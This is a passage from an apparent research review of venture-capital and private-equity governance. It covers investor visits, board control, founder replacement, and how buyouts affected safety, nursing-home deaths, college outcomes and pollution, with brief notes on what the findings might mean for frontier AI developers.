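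The researchers had no record of visits, so they surveyed 306 venture capitalists, all alumni of Stanford, MIT or Dartmouth, and 83% agreed that a direct flight would make them visit a company more often. Only 14.5% of the people contacted replied, and investors might say they would visit more often without actually doing so. Airline ticket data provide better evidence, showing that passenger traffic between two cities rose by about 15% after a new route opened. If venture capitalists responded like other passengers, someone who had visited a company six times a year would have made about one more visit. A 3% effect on patents seems believable for one extra visit a year.

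It isn't clear what the investors did on these visits. Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, a Harvard economist who was not involved in the study, suggested to MIT News that attentive investors may tolerate more risk, which lets a company experiment, or may impose discipline and hold it to its targets. At an AI developer, the first kind of investor might encourage more ambitious projects, and the second might push the company to release a model on schedule. Neither would necessarily make the company more careful with a product that could be dangerous, and patents and exits don't measure caution.

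The study also can't separate the effect of the board from that of the investor's other work. A visiting lead investor may attend a board meeting, interview a job candidate or have dinner with the founder, and more than a third of lead investors don't get a board seat. No one recorded how the directors voted. The companies with new routes were also unusual: they were 1,236 miles from their investor on average and less likely than others to be in Northern California. The data end in 2006, and routine video calls may have made distance matter less since then. Even in the survey, investors were least likely to agree that a direct flight would improve communication.

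Fu's more recent data partly address this last point. To estimate how easy it was to travel between an investor and a company each month, Fu used the number of unrelated people whose phones appeared near both offices, mostly at weekends. When travel was easier, investors visited more, and the companies they visited were more likely to reach a valuation of $1 billion. The data include the pandemic, when many meetings moved online, but the main results were similar in the years before it.

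### Choosing companies or improving them

The evidence from flights shows that involvement has some effect, but not how much of a good investor's success it explains. In *How Smart Is Smart Money?*, Sørensen (2007) tried to measure this by comparing experienced venture capitalists with inexperienced ones. Companies backed by experienced investors are more likely to go public, either because these investors help more (influence) or because the best companies go to them (sorting).

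To separate the two, Sørensen adapted a model of how students and colleges find each other. Suppose two equally promising start-ups are looking for money. One has few good rivals for funding and gets an experienced investor, while the other has many and has to accept a newcomer. If those rivals affect a start-up's success only by changing who invests in it, a later difference in success must come from the investor. That assumption could fail, for example if the rivals also compete for the same customers.

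Chicago Booth's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered 1,666 investments by 75 venture capitalists between 1982 and 1995. An investor with no experience who picked companies at random would have seen 15.1% of them go public. For an investor with 225 earlier investments, the figure was 38.9%. Influence accounted for 10 points of the 23.8-point gap, or about 40%, and sorting for the other 13.8. In the published version, sorting was almost twice as important as influence, which would put influence's share closer to a third.

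In a survey by Gompers and colleagues, 49% of venture capital firms said the most important source of value was choosing companies, 27% said it was the help they give after investing, and 23% said it was finding potential investments. About 85% considered both choosing and helping important.

Influence in Sørensen's sense is broader than involvement. A well-known investor may help a company without ever visiting it, because customers, recruits and banks take the investor's stake as a sign of quality. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this problem, since a new flight doesn't change an investor's reputation. But their study measures the effect of a little more contact from an investor who was already involved, so it doesn't show how the company would have done with no involvement.

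Venture capitalists also join the boards of established listed companies, including some that never had venture backing. According to *Venture Capitalists on Boards of Mature Public Firms*, these companies spend more on research, innovate more and improve their operating performance after the appointment. But a company that has already decided to innovate is more likely to want a venture capitalist on its board, so the appointment may result from the change rather than cause it.

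### Overcommitted investors

If involvement helps, companies should do worse when their investors are too busy. The evidence on this is mostly about choosing companies rather than overseeing them. In *Busy Venture Capitalists and Investment Performance*, Abuzov (2025) studied investments that venture capitalists made while they were also taking another company public, which takes up much of a partner's time. The start-ups they funded then were 9% less likely to go public or be acquired, and those that did returned lower multiples of the money invested. The gap was larger when the investor had a heavier workload or the start-up was harder to evaluate.

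Abuzov interprets this as poor screening by people who were short of time. A distracted partner may also neglect a new company in its first months, so weak oversight could explain some of the gap. Either explanation is a warning for boards, because directors need time both to judge proposals and to supervise what follows, and too many other commitments can leave them short of time for both.

Bernstein and colleagues roughly calculated whether investors should have visited more often before the new flights. They concluded that the expected gain was probably too small to justify expensive measures such as hiring extra partners. By the earlier condition for monitoring, an investor's share of the gain from another visit may not cover the visit's cost, so even an owner with a large stake may rationally give a company much less attention than would be best for it.

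Founders ask one another about investors before accepting their money, so, as Fu points out, helping a company can improve an investor's reputation even if the company fails. This may explain why investors spend so much time on failing companies. Fu estimates that when a venture firm visits all its existing companies 10% more often, about 16% more start-ups come to pitch over the next six months. Founders also rate the firm about 5% higher in online reviews, and its later investments are more likely to reach a valuation of $1 billion. Fu roughly estimates that these benefits are worth as much to the firm as the improvement in the companies it visits.

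The numbers look too large to take literally. At 0.4 visits a month, 10% more means one extra visit to each company every two years, which seems unlikely to bring in a sixth more pitches. Part of the effect may come from the method, because a new road or train service near the investor's office would make it easier for founders to come and pitch as well as for the investor to visit companies. Fu adjusts for changes that affect a whole city, but not for changes in one neighbourhood. The reviews don't depend on founders' travel in the same way, so they are better evidence that helping a company improves an investor's reputation. That reputation is valuable only to an investor who expects to compete for new companies, and investors earn it by giving the kind of help that founders like.

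## Who controls a venture board, and does replacing the founder help?

An investor can visit and advise a start-up without controlling its board, but replacing the chief executive usually takes a majority of the directors. Venture capitalists rarely have that majority at the start. They used to gain it fairly soon, but by the 2010s many founders were keeping control for longer. The best-known study of founder replacement finds that companies do better afterwards, but its estimates vary too much to show by how much.

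Board votes matter even to investors with strong contracts, because a veto lets them block a sale or a new share issue, but only the board can start one. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) cites research by Broughman and Fried on start-up sales. When investors didn't control the board, founders and other ordinary shareholders were more likely to receive money before the investors had been repaid in full. The investors needed other directors' votes and had to make concessions to get them.

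Board control also tends to stay with whoever the contract gives it to. Venture investors' other rights often depend on the company's performance, but board control depended on financial results in only one of the 213 contracts that Kaplan and Strömberg studied in 2003. A founder who negotiates a board majority will therefore usually keep it after a bad year, at least until the company needs more money.

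### How control passes from founders to investors

A study by Ewens and Malenko, published in final form in the *Journal of Finance* in 2026, covers the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with Form D filings, which companies submit to the US securities regulator when they sell shares privately, and looked up many of the directors by hand. The commercial database often omits executives who sit on the board, so using it alone would have changed who appeared to control the board in 49% of cases.

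The average board had 4.5 members across all the years in which a company raised money. It grew mainly because investors joined:

| Average number of directors | First round | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Founders and other executives | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Independent directors | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| **Total** | **3.6** | **4.6** | **5.3** | **5.8** |

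Founders and executives hardly lose any seats. They lose control because the board grows around them.

Ewens and Malenko counted a group of directors (executives, investors or independents) as controlling the board if it had more than half the seats, or exactly half with the rest split between the other two groups. At the first financing, founders and executives controlled 47% of boards and investors controlled 20%. At the second, 36% of boards had *shared control*, meaning neither side had a majority. The typical board then had two executives, two investors and one independent director, who had the deciding vote when the executives and investors disagreed. By the fourth financing, investors controlled 62% of boards.

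Control usually passed from founders to investors through this shared stage. When founders lost control between one financing year and the next, the board moved to shared control 71% of the time and otherwise straight to investor control. When shared control ended, control went to investors 85% of the time, and they seldom gave it back.

The simplest explanation is that founders sell more of the company each time they raise money. Suppose they sell 25% in the first round, 20% in the second and 15% in the third. The share that investors haven't bought is then

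$$0.75\times0.80\times0.85=0.51.$$

Ewens and Malenko estimated founders' stakes in this way and found that founders with larger stakes were more likely to control the board. But control still shifted towards investors from round to round among companies where founders' stakes were similar, so ownership explains only part of the change. The calculation requires the price of each round, which many start-ups don't disclose, and those that do tend to be the successful ones.

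Economic theory offers other reasons for the shift in control. At first a start-up depends on the founder's ideas and knowledge, and a founder who could lose the company at any moment has less reason to put years of work into it. Later, the company has a product and needs people who can run a larger business. Founders and investors may also disagree more as time passes, because venture funds eventually have to sell their shares and founders often prefer to wait. The shift fits all of these explanations, so it can't show which matters most.

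### What the deciding vote is for

Independent directors sat on about half of the boards, although no law requires a private start-up to have any. If founders and investors wanted only advice, they could have set up an advisory panel without votes. Both sides might have reason to give an outsider the deciding vote.

Suppose an investor has paid $20 million for preferred shares that can convert into 40% of a start-up. Another company offers to buy the start-up for $25 million. The investor would take $20 million of that and leave $5 million for the founders. If the start-up turns the offer down, it will end up worth either $100 million or nothing. These are the average payoffs in millions of dollars:

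| | Investor | Founders | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Continue, with a 40% chance of success | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Continue, with a 20% chance of success | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The investor prefers to sell and the founders prefer to continue at either chance of success, so whichever side controls the board will sometimes choose the option worth less overall.

A side payment can fix this when the founders have control. If the chance of success is only 20%, the investor can offer them $8 million from its share of the sale proceeds to agree to a sale. The founders then get $13 million instead of $12 million, and the investor gets $12 million instead of $8 million. But an investor who expects to make such payments may not invest at all. If the investor has control and the chance is 40%, the founders would be willing to pay the investor to keep the company going, but they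 probably don't have the cash.

The legal scholar Brian Broughman developed the theory that Ewens and Malenko build on. In his model, the board can also choose a compromise, such as selling a little later, and an independent director with the deciding vote tends to pick it. The founder and the investors both accept this arrangement in advance because it protects each from the other. The director only has to be less biased than they are.

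If independent directors are there to mediate, they should be more common where investors and founders expect to clash. Ewens and Malenko identified venture firms that had replaced unusually many chief executives. When one of these firms took part in the first financing round, the start-up was 7.5 percentage points more likely to have an independent director (the average was 37%) and 3.4 points more likely to have one with the deciding vote (the average was 18%). Independent directors were less common when the investors had already backed a company with the same founder or chief executive, and presumably trusted that person.

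An investor who often replaces people might also want a board ally who only looks independent. About 20% of independent directors at the first round had worked or invested with someone else on the board, nearly always an investor, rising to 30% by the fourth round. When Ewens and Malenko counted these directors with the side they knew, 10% to 13% of the boards with shared control were reclassified as investor-controlled. Most independent directors therefore seem to be real outsiders, although friendships might not appear in the records.

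Ewens and Malenko also point out that independent directors usually receive ordinary shares, which gives them less reason to favour the investors. But ordinary shares may bias them towards the founders instead. In the example, a director with ordinary shares would gain from continuing even when selling is worth more overall, as the founders would.

This kind of independent director has to be fair to the founders and investors, who chose the director together, but has no special duty to customers or the public. A frontier AI developer that copied the arrangement would have someone to settle disputes about when to sell the company, but not necessarily anyone whose job was to ask whether a model is safe.

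### Why founders began to keep control for longer

Ewens and Malenko found that control of venture boards shifted from investors toward founders. Among companies that first raised venture capital in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round, compared with only about 25% among companies that first raised it in 2013. Founder control almost doubled, while shared control stayed about as common.

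Ewens and Malenko think the main reason is that capital became plentiful. A 1996 change in American law made it easier for venture funds to raise large sums and for start-ups to find investors in other states. Later, mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds began investing directly in private companies. A founder with several offers can turn down an investor who insists on controlling the board. Over the same decades, investors also got fewer other protections, such as the right to demand their money back after some years.

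Many other things changed between 2003 and 2013, so the trend alone is weak evidence for this explanation. Ewens and Malenko therefore looked at a sudden drop in how much money some start-ups needed. In early 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet. A new internet company no longer had to buy servers before it had any customers, but a company making medical devices saved much less. If investors get control because founders need their money, founders in the industries that benefited should have kept control more often after 2006.

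In a difference-in-differences comparison with other industries, founder control of boards at the Series A round, usually the first large one, rose by 6.7 percentage points from an average of 36%, and investor control fell by 7.3 points from an average of 29%. The result hardly changed when Ewens and Malenko looked only at boards with at least one investor, so it doesn't just reflect investors who stopped taking seats.

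The comparison is convincing evidence that cheaper computing shifted control to founders, but weaker evidence of why. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had earlier found that investors responded to cloud computing by putting smaller sums into more companies. An investor with many small stakes has less time for each board and less to gain from controlling it. Some founders may therefore have kept control because their investors no longer cared much about having it.

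The prices investors pay for their stakes are a more direct measure of bargaining power. On average, founders controlled 46% of boards after the first round. Compared with ordinary times, that share was 7 percentage points higher when investors in the industry had recently been getting unusually small stakes for their money, and 13 points lower when they had been getting unusually large ones. Ewens and Malenko also tried the amount of unspent venture capital in a region and the number of acquisitions in an industry, which gave noisier but broadly consistent results.

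The sample underrepresents California, whose companies make up 39% of it but 50% of the start-ups that Ewens and Malenko had to leave out, mostly because those companies could raise money within the state and avoid the federal filing. The trend still appears in information technology and in healthcare when each is examined separately. The data stop in 2017 because fewer and fewer start-ups were filing the forms. In a later summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Malenko wrote that capital has become scarcer and investors have regained some bargaining power.

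It isn't clear what this predicts for a frontier AI developer. Founders gained control when cloud computing reduced the amount of money they needed, so a frontier developer's enormous need for capital should strengthen its investors. But if many investors compete to provide that capital, each has little power to insist on a board seat, and this competition may matter more than the amount the company needs.

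A large investment doesn't guarantee oversight, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is an extreme example. According to Malenko, the company had raised billions of dollars from outside investors while its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the only member of its board. Under the condition for monitoring described earlier, investors with stakes that large had good reason to pay for oversight, yet they accepted terms that gave them no board seats. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

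A proper board might not have uncovered the fraud, because a founder willing to deceive investors would probably have tried to deceive directors too. But other directors could at least have asked for the accounts and dismissed a chief executive who refused to produce them.

### When boards replace founders

Lerner (1995), in *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms*, found that venture capitalists take more seats on a start-up's board around the time its chief executive changes, while the number of other outsiders stays the same. Lerner reasoned that investors who monitor closely should become more involved when a company needs more oversight. The investors might also take the seats to force the change. In either case, they seem to treat the change as their responsibility rather than that of the independent directors.

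Poor results are only one reason for replacing a founder. In a 2002 study of young Silicon Valley companies, Thomas Hellmann and Manju Puri found that those with venture backing were more likely than others to bring in an outside chief executive. They saw this as part of a wider process in which venture capitalists turn a founder's project into a professionally managed company. About 40% of the founders who lost their positions stayed on in another role, so replacement doesn't always mean a bitter break.

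Noam Wasserman's 2003 study of 202 start-ups, some of them venture-backed, examined what he called "the paradox of entrepreneurial success". A founder who meets an important target may be more likely to lose the top job as a result, because a growing company needs skills the founder might not have. A good product designer, for example, may not know how to manage a sales force.

The sensitivity of chief executive turnover to performance is even harder to interpret in start-ups than in buyouts, because a start-up's board may replace some chief executives when the company is failing and others when it is growing quickly. These two patterns can cancel out, making the board appear to ignore results that it is watching closely.

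### Does replacement improve results?

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) is the most ambitious study of whether replacing a founder helps. It covers 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which replaced at least one founder in an executive job. These companies were less likely than the others to go public or be sold at an attractive price. As with the dismissals in eastern Europe, the simple comparison is misleading, because many of the companies that replaced a founder were already in trouble. Good managers may also refuse to join a company in that position.

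To get around this problem, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. During the period they studied, 14 American states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce. When the agreements are hard to enforce, a start-up can more easily hire an experienced executive from another company, and its board is more likely to replace a founder. The legal changes had nothing to do with whether a particular start-up was struggling, so they could serve as an instrument for replacement.

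The executives who took over often came from companies likely to use such agreements. The most common previous employers were IBM, Oracle, HP and Cisco.

With the instrument, the result reverses, and replacing a founder makes a good exit more likely. The benefit is larger when the founder held a top job, and seems larger when the founder leaves the company altogether. Ewens and Marx conclude that replacing founders is one way venture capitalists improve their companies.

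The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The study's *Internet Appendix* gives estimates from two alternative versions of the analysis. One leaves out the adjustment for permanent differences between states. The other also compares companies that have the same investor:

| Effect of replacing a founder | Simple comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good exit | −6 points | +42 points |
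| Chance of a good exit, same investor | −8 points | +90 points |
| Value at exit | −25% | 5 times as high |
| Value at exit, same investor | −25% | 277 times as high |

(The appendix gives the effects on value in logarithms, converted here.) The estimate that a new chief executive makes a start-up worth 277 times as much is not credible. These figures are from robustness checks, not the study's main estimates. They all show a positive effect, but its size depends heavily on the method of calculation.

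This is because the laws had only a small effect on replacement. In the version that compares companies with the same investor, tightening the law made replacement about 4.4 percentage points less likely. The method therefore multiplies the change in exits by about 23, compared with about 13 in the east European study, and a 4-point fall in the chance of a good exit becomes an estimated effect of 90 points. The instrument in this version is also slightly weak, with a strength of 8 against the usual minimum of 10, compared with 14 in the other version.

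The method would also multiply any other effect of the laws. Non-compete agreements can restrict engineers and salespeople as well as executives, so a start-up in a state with weak enforcement may find it easier to hire all of them.

Ewens and Marx looked for signs of this in the states that changed their laws and found no significant link between enforcement and the total number of start-ups that went public or were sold. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of a few points. It is compatible with anything from 37% fewer exits after a state tightened its law to 13% more. They also found no clear effect on whether start-ups added staff, though that test covered only 625 companies.

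The result also applies mainly to founders whose replacement depended on whether the board could find an outsider. (Ewens was also an adviser to Correlation Ventures, the fund that supplied the data, and an investor in it, as the paper discloses.)

Conti and Graham reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup CEO Replacement and Performance*. They matched start-ups that had prominent investors with similar ones that didn't. Those with prominent investors were more likely to replace the chief executive, especially if the company was young or had weak governance. The new chief executives were mostly outsiders who had run a start-up before, and performance improved after they arrived. *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016), a summary of the research, calls the improvements large and robust. But matching accounts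 only for characteristics the researchers can observe, so the investors' skill at choosing companies, or their reputation, could explain part of the improvement.

Other research suggests that losing a founder can harm a start-up. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 US Census Bureau working paper, looked particularly at founders who died prematurely, because such deaths are unlikely to result from the company's performance. More employees left after a founder's departure, and the effect was larger in older and bigger start-ups. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) studied senior managers in Britain who had better opportunities elsewhere because of a government policy to support local businesses. Their departures significantly harmed the young companies they left.

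These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Ewens and Marx. A board can lose someone it wanted to keep to death or a better job offer, with no successor ready. A board that decides to replace a founder usually doubts that founder already, and it can look for a successor before it acts. Some loyal employees may still leave because the founder is gone, but a better chief executive can help the company more than their departure hurts it.

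The balance could be different in a large company that has kept its founder for many years. Ewens and Marx studied young start-ups, whereas the Census Bureau paper found the greatest loss of staff in older and larger ones. A frontier AI developer depends on researchers whom its competitors would be eager to hire. If many of them would leave with the founder, the directors may hesitate to dismiss the founder even when they have the votes.

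## What happens to safety, customers and the public?

Buyouts have made some companies safer for workers and customers, and others more harmful. Injury rates fell at listed companies after private-equity funds bought them, and restaurants did better in health inspections after buyouts. But nursing-home patients became more likely to die after buyouts, and students at for-profit colleges borrowed more and later earned less. The most promising explanation is that engaged owners prevent harm when it would cost them money, and neglect it when the losses fall on others. The studies measure the combined effect of everything a buyout changes, so they provide little evidence of the board's own effect. The claim that venture capitalists push companies to take too much risk rests mostly on theory.

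### Fewer injuries and cleaner restaurants

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) uses the injury logs that American employers give to the government. Its main sample covers 395 workplaces, each with at least 100 employees, at 114 listed companies that private-equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. The paper matches each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compares the four years before the buyout with the four years after.

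Before the buyouts, these workplaces had about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. The buyouts lowered that by 0.74 to 1.00, or 11 to 15%. The fall began in the second year, about when new working practices would start to have an effect, and lasted at least until the fourth.

A company can also lower its injury rate by reporting fewer injuries, but government safety inspectors on unannounced visits found fewer problems too. The chance that they found a serious violation fell by between a fifth and a third from its earlier level of 33%. The British interviewees had rated buyout boards slightly below listed boards on compliance, but these American companies apparently complied better once a fund owned them.

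Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more data and watched operations more closely. Some had made safety an explicit goal, since accidents lead to lost working time, fines and higher insurance premiums. Companies whose injury rates fell more were somewhat more likely to go public later, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

Injury rates fell despite the debt that buyouts added. They seem to have fallen less in buyouts that added more debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw (2013), in *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety*, found that injuries generally rise when companies have more debt or run short of cash.

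Restaurant chains offer an unusually good comparison group because a chain often owns some of its restaurants and lets independent operators, called franchisees, run others under the same name. A fund that buys the chain controls the restaurants the chain owns but has much less say over the franchised ones. Bernstein and Sheen (2016) compared the two groups in *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, using Florida health inspections from 2002 to 2012. The study covered 118 chains with about 3,400 restaurants, according to *Private Equity and Restaurants* from the Lundquist College of Business.

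Restaurants became cleaner, safer and better maintained after a buyout. The improvement was larger at restaurants the chain owned than at franchised ones, which suggests that the funds weren't simply picking chains that were already improving. In an early draft, Bernstein and Sheen reported the largest gains on violations that pose a critical risk to customers. Those violations became steadily less common over the five years after a buyout, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Menu prices fell slightly.

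### Nursing homes and colleges

The most serious evidence of harm comes from *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021; figures here are from the 2023 revision). The paper compares 1,674 American nursing homes that funds bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. Its data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients, who were usually there to recover after hospital treatment. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, paid for most of the care.

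About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving. In a difference-in-differences comparison, a buyout raised this death rate by only 0.3 percentage points. But the homes began admitting healthier patients after a buyout, fewer of whom had dementia or depression. This would hide any harm from worse care.

Gupta and colleagues therefore used distance as an instrument for the choice of home, because most people choose one nearby. For each patient they calculated

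$$D=\text{miles to the nearest fund-owned home}-\text{miles to the nearest other home}.$$

When $D$ was five miles lower, a patient was 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter a fund-owned home. Patients with high and low values of $D$ were very similar in age and recorded health. From this, Gupta and colleagues estimate that going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11%, which implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. An earlier version, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, gave similar figures of 10% and 20,150 deaths, and the version published in 2024 keeps the 11%.

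Distance is a far stronger instrument than those in the studies of chief executives, with a strength above 220, but it still relies on small differences. Suppose living five miles closer makes a patient 2.6 percentage points more likely to enter a fund-owned home, and entering one raises the risk of death by 2 percentage points. The death rate among patients who live closer should then be only about 0.05 percentage points higher, and a slight difference in health between the two groups could produce that. Gupta and colleagues checked for such a difference and found that patients living farther from fund-owned homes were, if anything, very slightly sicker, which would make the true effect larger than the estimate.

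The gap between 0.3 and 2 points also needs explaining. If both methods measure the same thing, fund-owned homes must have admitted patients who were about 1.7 points less likely to die, for reasons that don't appear in their age or medical records. That is possible, because a home can turn away people who look frail, but it would be a lot of hidden selection. The harm is probably real, but its size is less certain than the figure of 22,500 suggests.

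Staffing cuts explain part of the rise in deaths. Nursing assistants and other front-line nurses, who help patients move, wash and avoid infections, worked about 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research that this reduction would raise the death rate by about 0.25 points, an eighth of the 2-point effect. Patients also lost mobility and reported more pain. Healthier patients suffered most relative to their usual risk, perhaps because they depended more on basic attention than on medical care.

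Fund-owned homes also kept some patients longer. Medicare pays about $515 a day whatever the quality of care, while an extra day costs a home roughly $160 on average. Medicare covers the full cost for the first 20 days. The bill for each stay rose by 8%, so taxpayers paid more even though the results were worse.

The nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare is an example of the harm debt can do. The private-equity firm Carlyle bought it for about $6.3 billion in 2007, borrowing three quarters of the money. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and ManorCare had to start paying rent on them. The *Washington Post* found that care deteriorated after the sale. In 2018 the chain went bankrupt because it couldn't pay its rent and interest.

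Other research on nursing homes is less negative. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little sign of worse care for long-stay residents, and studies of the COVID-19 pandemic in which fund-owned homes did as well as other homes or better. Their own estimates suggest that the patients least inclined to choose a fund-owned home were no worse off there.

For-profit colleges resemble nursing homes in that the government pays most of the bill and customers struggle to judge quality. Federal grants and guaranteed loans supply about 90% of these colleges' revenue, according to an early summary (2017) of *When Investor Incentives and Consumer Interests Diverge*. The 2018 paper, by Eaton, Howell and Yannelis, studied 88 deals involving 994 schools. Tuition and debt per student rose after the buyouts. When the government let students borrow more, schools owned by funds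 were better at capturing the extra money.

Eaton and colleagues found that students got less for their money after a buyout. The schools spent less on education, fewer students graduated, and graduates earned less and were less likely to repay their loans. Neither the investors' choice of schools nor a change in the mix of students fully explains these results. Applicants can't easily judge beforehand what a degree will be worth, and those who borrow don't bear the cost until long after the college has been paid.

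### Does the cost of causing harm explain the difference?

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $k$ and prevents harm worth $H$ on average. Without the measure, the company would pay a fraction $q$ of that harm through fines, lawsuits, insurance or lost customers. The measure is worthwhile for society when $H>k$, but it raises the company's profit only when

$$qH>k.$$

Suppose the measure costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of harm. A company that would pay for half of the harm saves $10 million, so it gains by adopting the measure. A company that would pay for only a tenth saves $2 million, so it would lose money by adopting it. The size of the owner's stake doesn't change this result, because an owner with 84% of the shares bears 84% of the cost and receives 84% of the saving. But a large stake gives the owner more reason to do the calculation. A part-time board might never discuss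 the measure, whereas an engaged board is more likely to adopt it in the first company and drop it in the second.

Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, makes a similar argument and tests it on 166,279 American oil and gas wells that companies fracked between 2010 and 2021. Fracking means pumping water and chemicals, some of them toxic, into rock to release oil or gas. The risk of being punished for pollution varies between states, so Bellon could compare wells that the same company fracked in the same year under stricter and looser enforcement.

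Fund ownership reduced the use of toxic chemicals by 24.8% in states with above-median enforcement. In states that mostly vote Democratic, which tend to regulate pollution more strictly, the reduction was 52.2%.

A change in federal policy provided a better test. In 2015 the government issued a rule that would have restricted fracking on federal land and Native American reservations. A judge blocked it in 2016, and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2017. Companies then had little reason to expect strict rules there until a new court challenge in 2018. During that period, fund-backed companies used about 40% more toxic chemicals at wells on this land, relative to their wells elsewhere. Fund-backed companies apparently polluted less where pollution was risky for them, but more where that risk had fallen.

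The 2025 published version of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* reaches the same conclusion, but its emphasis differs from that of an early abstract, where Bellon reported a 70% overall fall in toxic pollution. Bellon also cites a study by Shive and Forster that linked fund ownership to more pollution or no change.

Bellon suggests that liability can reconcile the results from the other industries:

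| Setting | What happened after buyouts | What harm costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces of listed companies | 11 to 15% fewer injuries | Fines, insurance, lost working time |
| Restaurants | Fewer critical health violations | Failed inspections, lawsuits, lost customers |
| Wells in states with strict enforcement | 25% less use of toxic chemicals | Penalties and restrictions |
| Wells where new rules became unlikely | 40% more use of toxic chemicals | Less than before |
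| Nursing homes | 11% higher risk of death | Little revenue, because daily payments don't depend on quality |
| For-profit colleges | Lower graduation rates and earnings | Little revenue, because federal aid covers most tuition |

### How well the explanation holds up

The nursing home evidence gives this idea some support. Official ratings of how well homes followed care standards fell only at those that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare. The homes also gave patients about 10% more time with registered nurses, whom regulators watch closely, while cutting the hours of less qualified staff. Gupta and colleagues point out that managers may have wanted to protect the sickest patients, but either way they cut where regulators were less likely to object.

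Investors' industry experience had opposite effects in restaurants and nursing homes. Restaurants improved most when the fund's partners already knew the business, while nursing-home quality declined mainly in homes that specialist health-care funds had bought. Owners who understand a business well can make it safer, but they can also find cuts that nobody will punish. This complicates the case for putting experts on the board, because they may use their expertise to pursue whatever goal the owner has.

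The findings on nursing homes fit less well, because nursing homes have plenty of formal oversight. Inspectors visit them, the government publishes star ratings, and families can sue. But poor care seems to have few consequences for the company. Patients rarely respond to the ratings, and it is hard to prove that better care would have saved someone who was already frail. So whether a harm is legally punishable matters less than whether the company will actually face consequences for it.

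The results on injuries are also hard to reconcile with the idea that funds improve safety to save on fines and insurance premiums. Privately owned companies pay these too, yet Cohn and colleagues found no fall in injuries after funds bought them, though with only 108 such workplaces they could easily have missed one. They suggest that listed companies may have been neglecting safety to meet short-term profit targets and that a buyout would ease this pressure, but their evidence is indirect. Stock-market pressure can't explain Bellon's published results, because the companies in them were already private.

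Debt, rather than liability, may explain part of the pattern. Quality fell most at nursing homes with heavy financial obligations, and injury rates improved less in companies that borrowed more. But debt alone doesn't explain why workplaces and restaurants improved. Debt probably makes results worse in every industry, and the owner's incentives probably determine whether other changes make up for it.

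Apart from Bellon's study, the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from comparing a few industries after their results were known. With so few cases, several other differences between the industries would fit the results equally well. For example, restaurants and factories depend less on public money than nursing homes and colleges do. Studying another industry in which customers can judge quality but can't sue, or can sue but can't judge quality, would help test the explanation.

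These studies also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Injuries happen every year, so a fund sees the cost in its insurance premiums and can measure the improvement before it sells. An explosion expected once in fifty years has less than a 12% chance of occurring during a six-year holding period, so a fund that skips precautions against it will usually have sold the company before one happens.

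Cohn and colleagues suggest that a fund would still have reason to be careful, because the next buyer should pay less for a neglected company. This works only if the buyer can see the neglect, and deferred maintenance is much easier to hide than a high injury rate. The resale price also matters less when the fund can get its money out another way, as Carlyle did by selling ManorCare's buildings.

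Large liabilities don't always prevent disasters at listed companies either. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. Investigators found that managers under intense pressure to cut costs had twice dropped plans to replace a pressure valve from draft budgets. The most serious risks from an advanced AI model would probably resemble this accident more than the routine injuries that buyouts reduced.

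### Control matters, but the board's part is unclear

Some of the studies show that it matters whether the fund has control. Chain-owned restaurants improved more than franchised ones. Bellon found something similar in contracts called DrillCos, in which a fund pays for wells in return for a share of the income but has no power over the company's managers. Companies with these contracts didn't reduce pollution, even in states with strict enforcement, so money from a private-equity fund was evidently not enough.

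Owners don't have to exercise control through the board, though. Among the studies here, only Cohn and colleagues directly tested for a link between the board and safety. They found that injury rates fell by about the same amount whether or not the company replaced its chair, added directors or put the fund's own executives on the board. If anything, they fell less when the company replaced its chief executive.

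This result is a reason not to credit directors with the improvement, but it isn't strong evidence that they did nothing. The test measures only who sat on the board, not how they behaved. One fund might have greatly improved safety with a single active director, while another added three who ignored it. The interviews suggest that closer monitoring spread through the whole organisation, and a board could have started that without changing its membership. At the pottery retailer Garden Ridge, for instance, a partner in the fund worked various hourly jobs at the company to learn how it operated.

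Gupta and colleagues also didn't compare nursing homes with more and less active boards, so they can't say whether directors ordered the staff cuts, failed to notice them or objected. Their result shows that a controlling owner with strong incentives doesn't reliably protect customers, but it doesn't show whether an equally engaged board with a duty to patients would have protected them.

### Why a venture fund may want more risk

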